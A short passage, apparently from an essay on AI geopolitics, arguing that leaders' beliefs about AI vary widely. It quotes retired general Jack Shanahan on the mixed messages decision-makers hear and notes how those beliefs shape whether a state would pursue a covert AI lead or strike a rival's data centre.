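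Assumptions about leaders' beliefs may be the hardest to check, and there is little reason to expect all leaders to believe the same thing. Pruet and colleagues quote the retired American general Jack Shanahan, who says decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. A government that believes the second claim has little reason to start a covert project to gain a decisive lead, or to bomb a rival's data centre to stop one.
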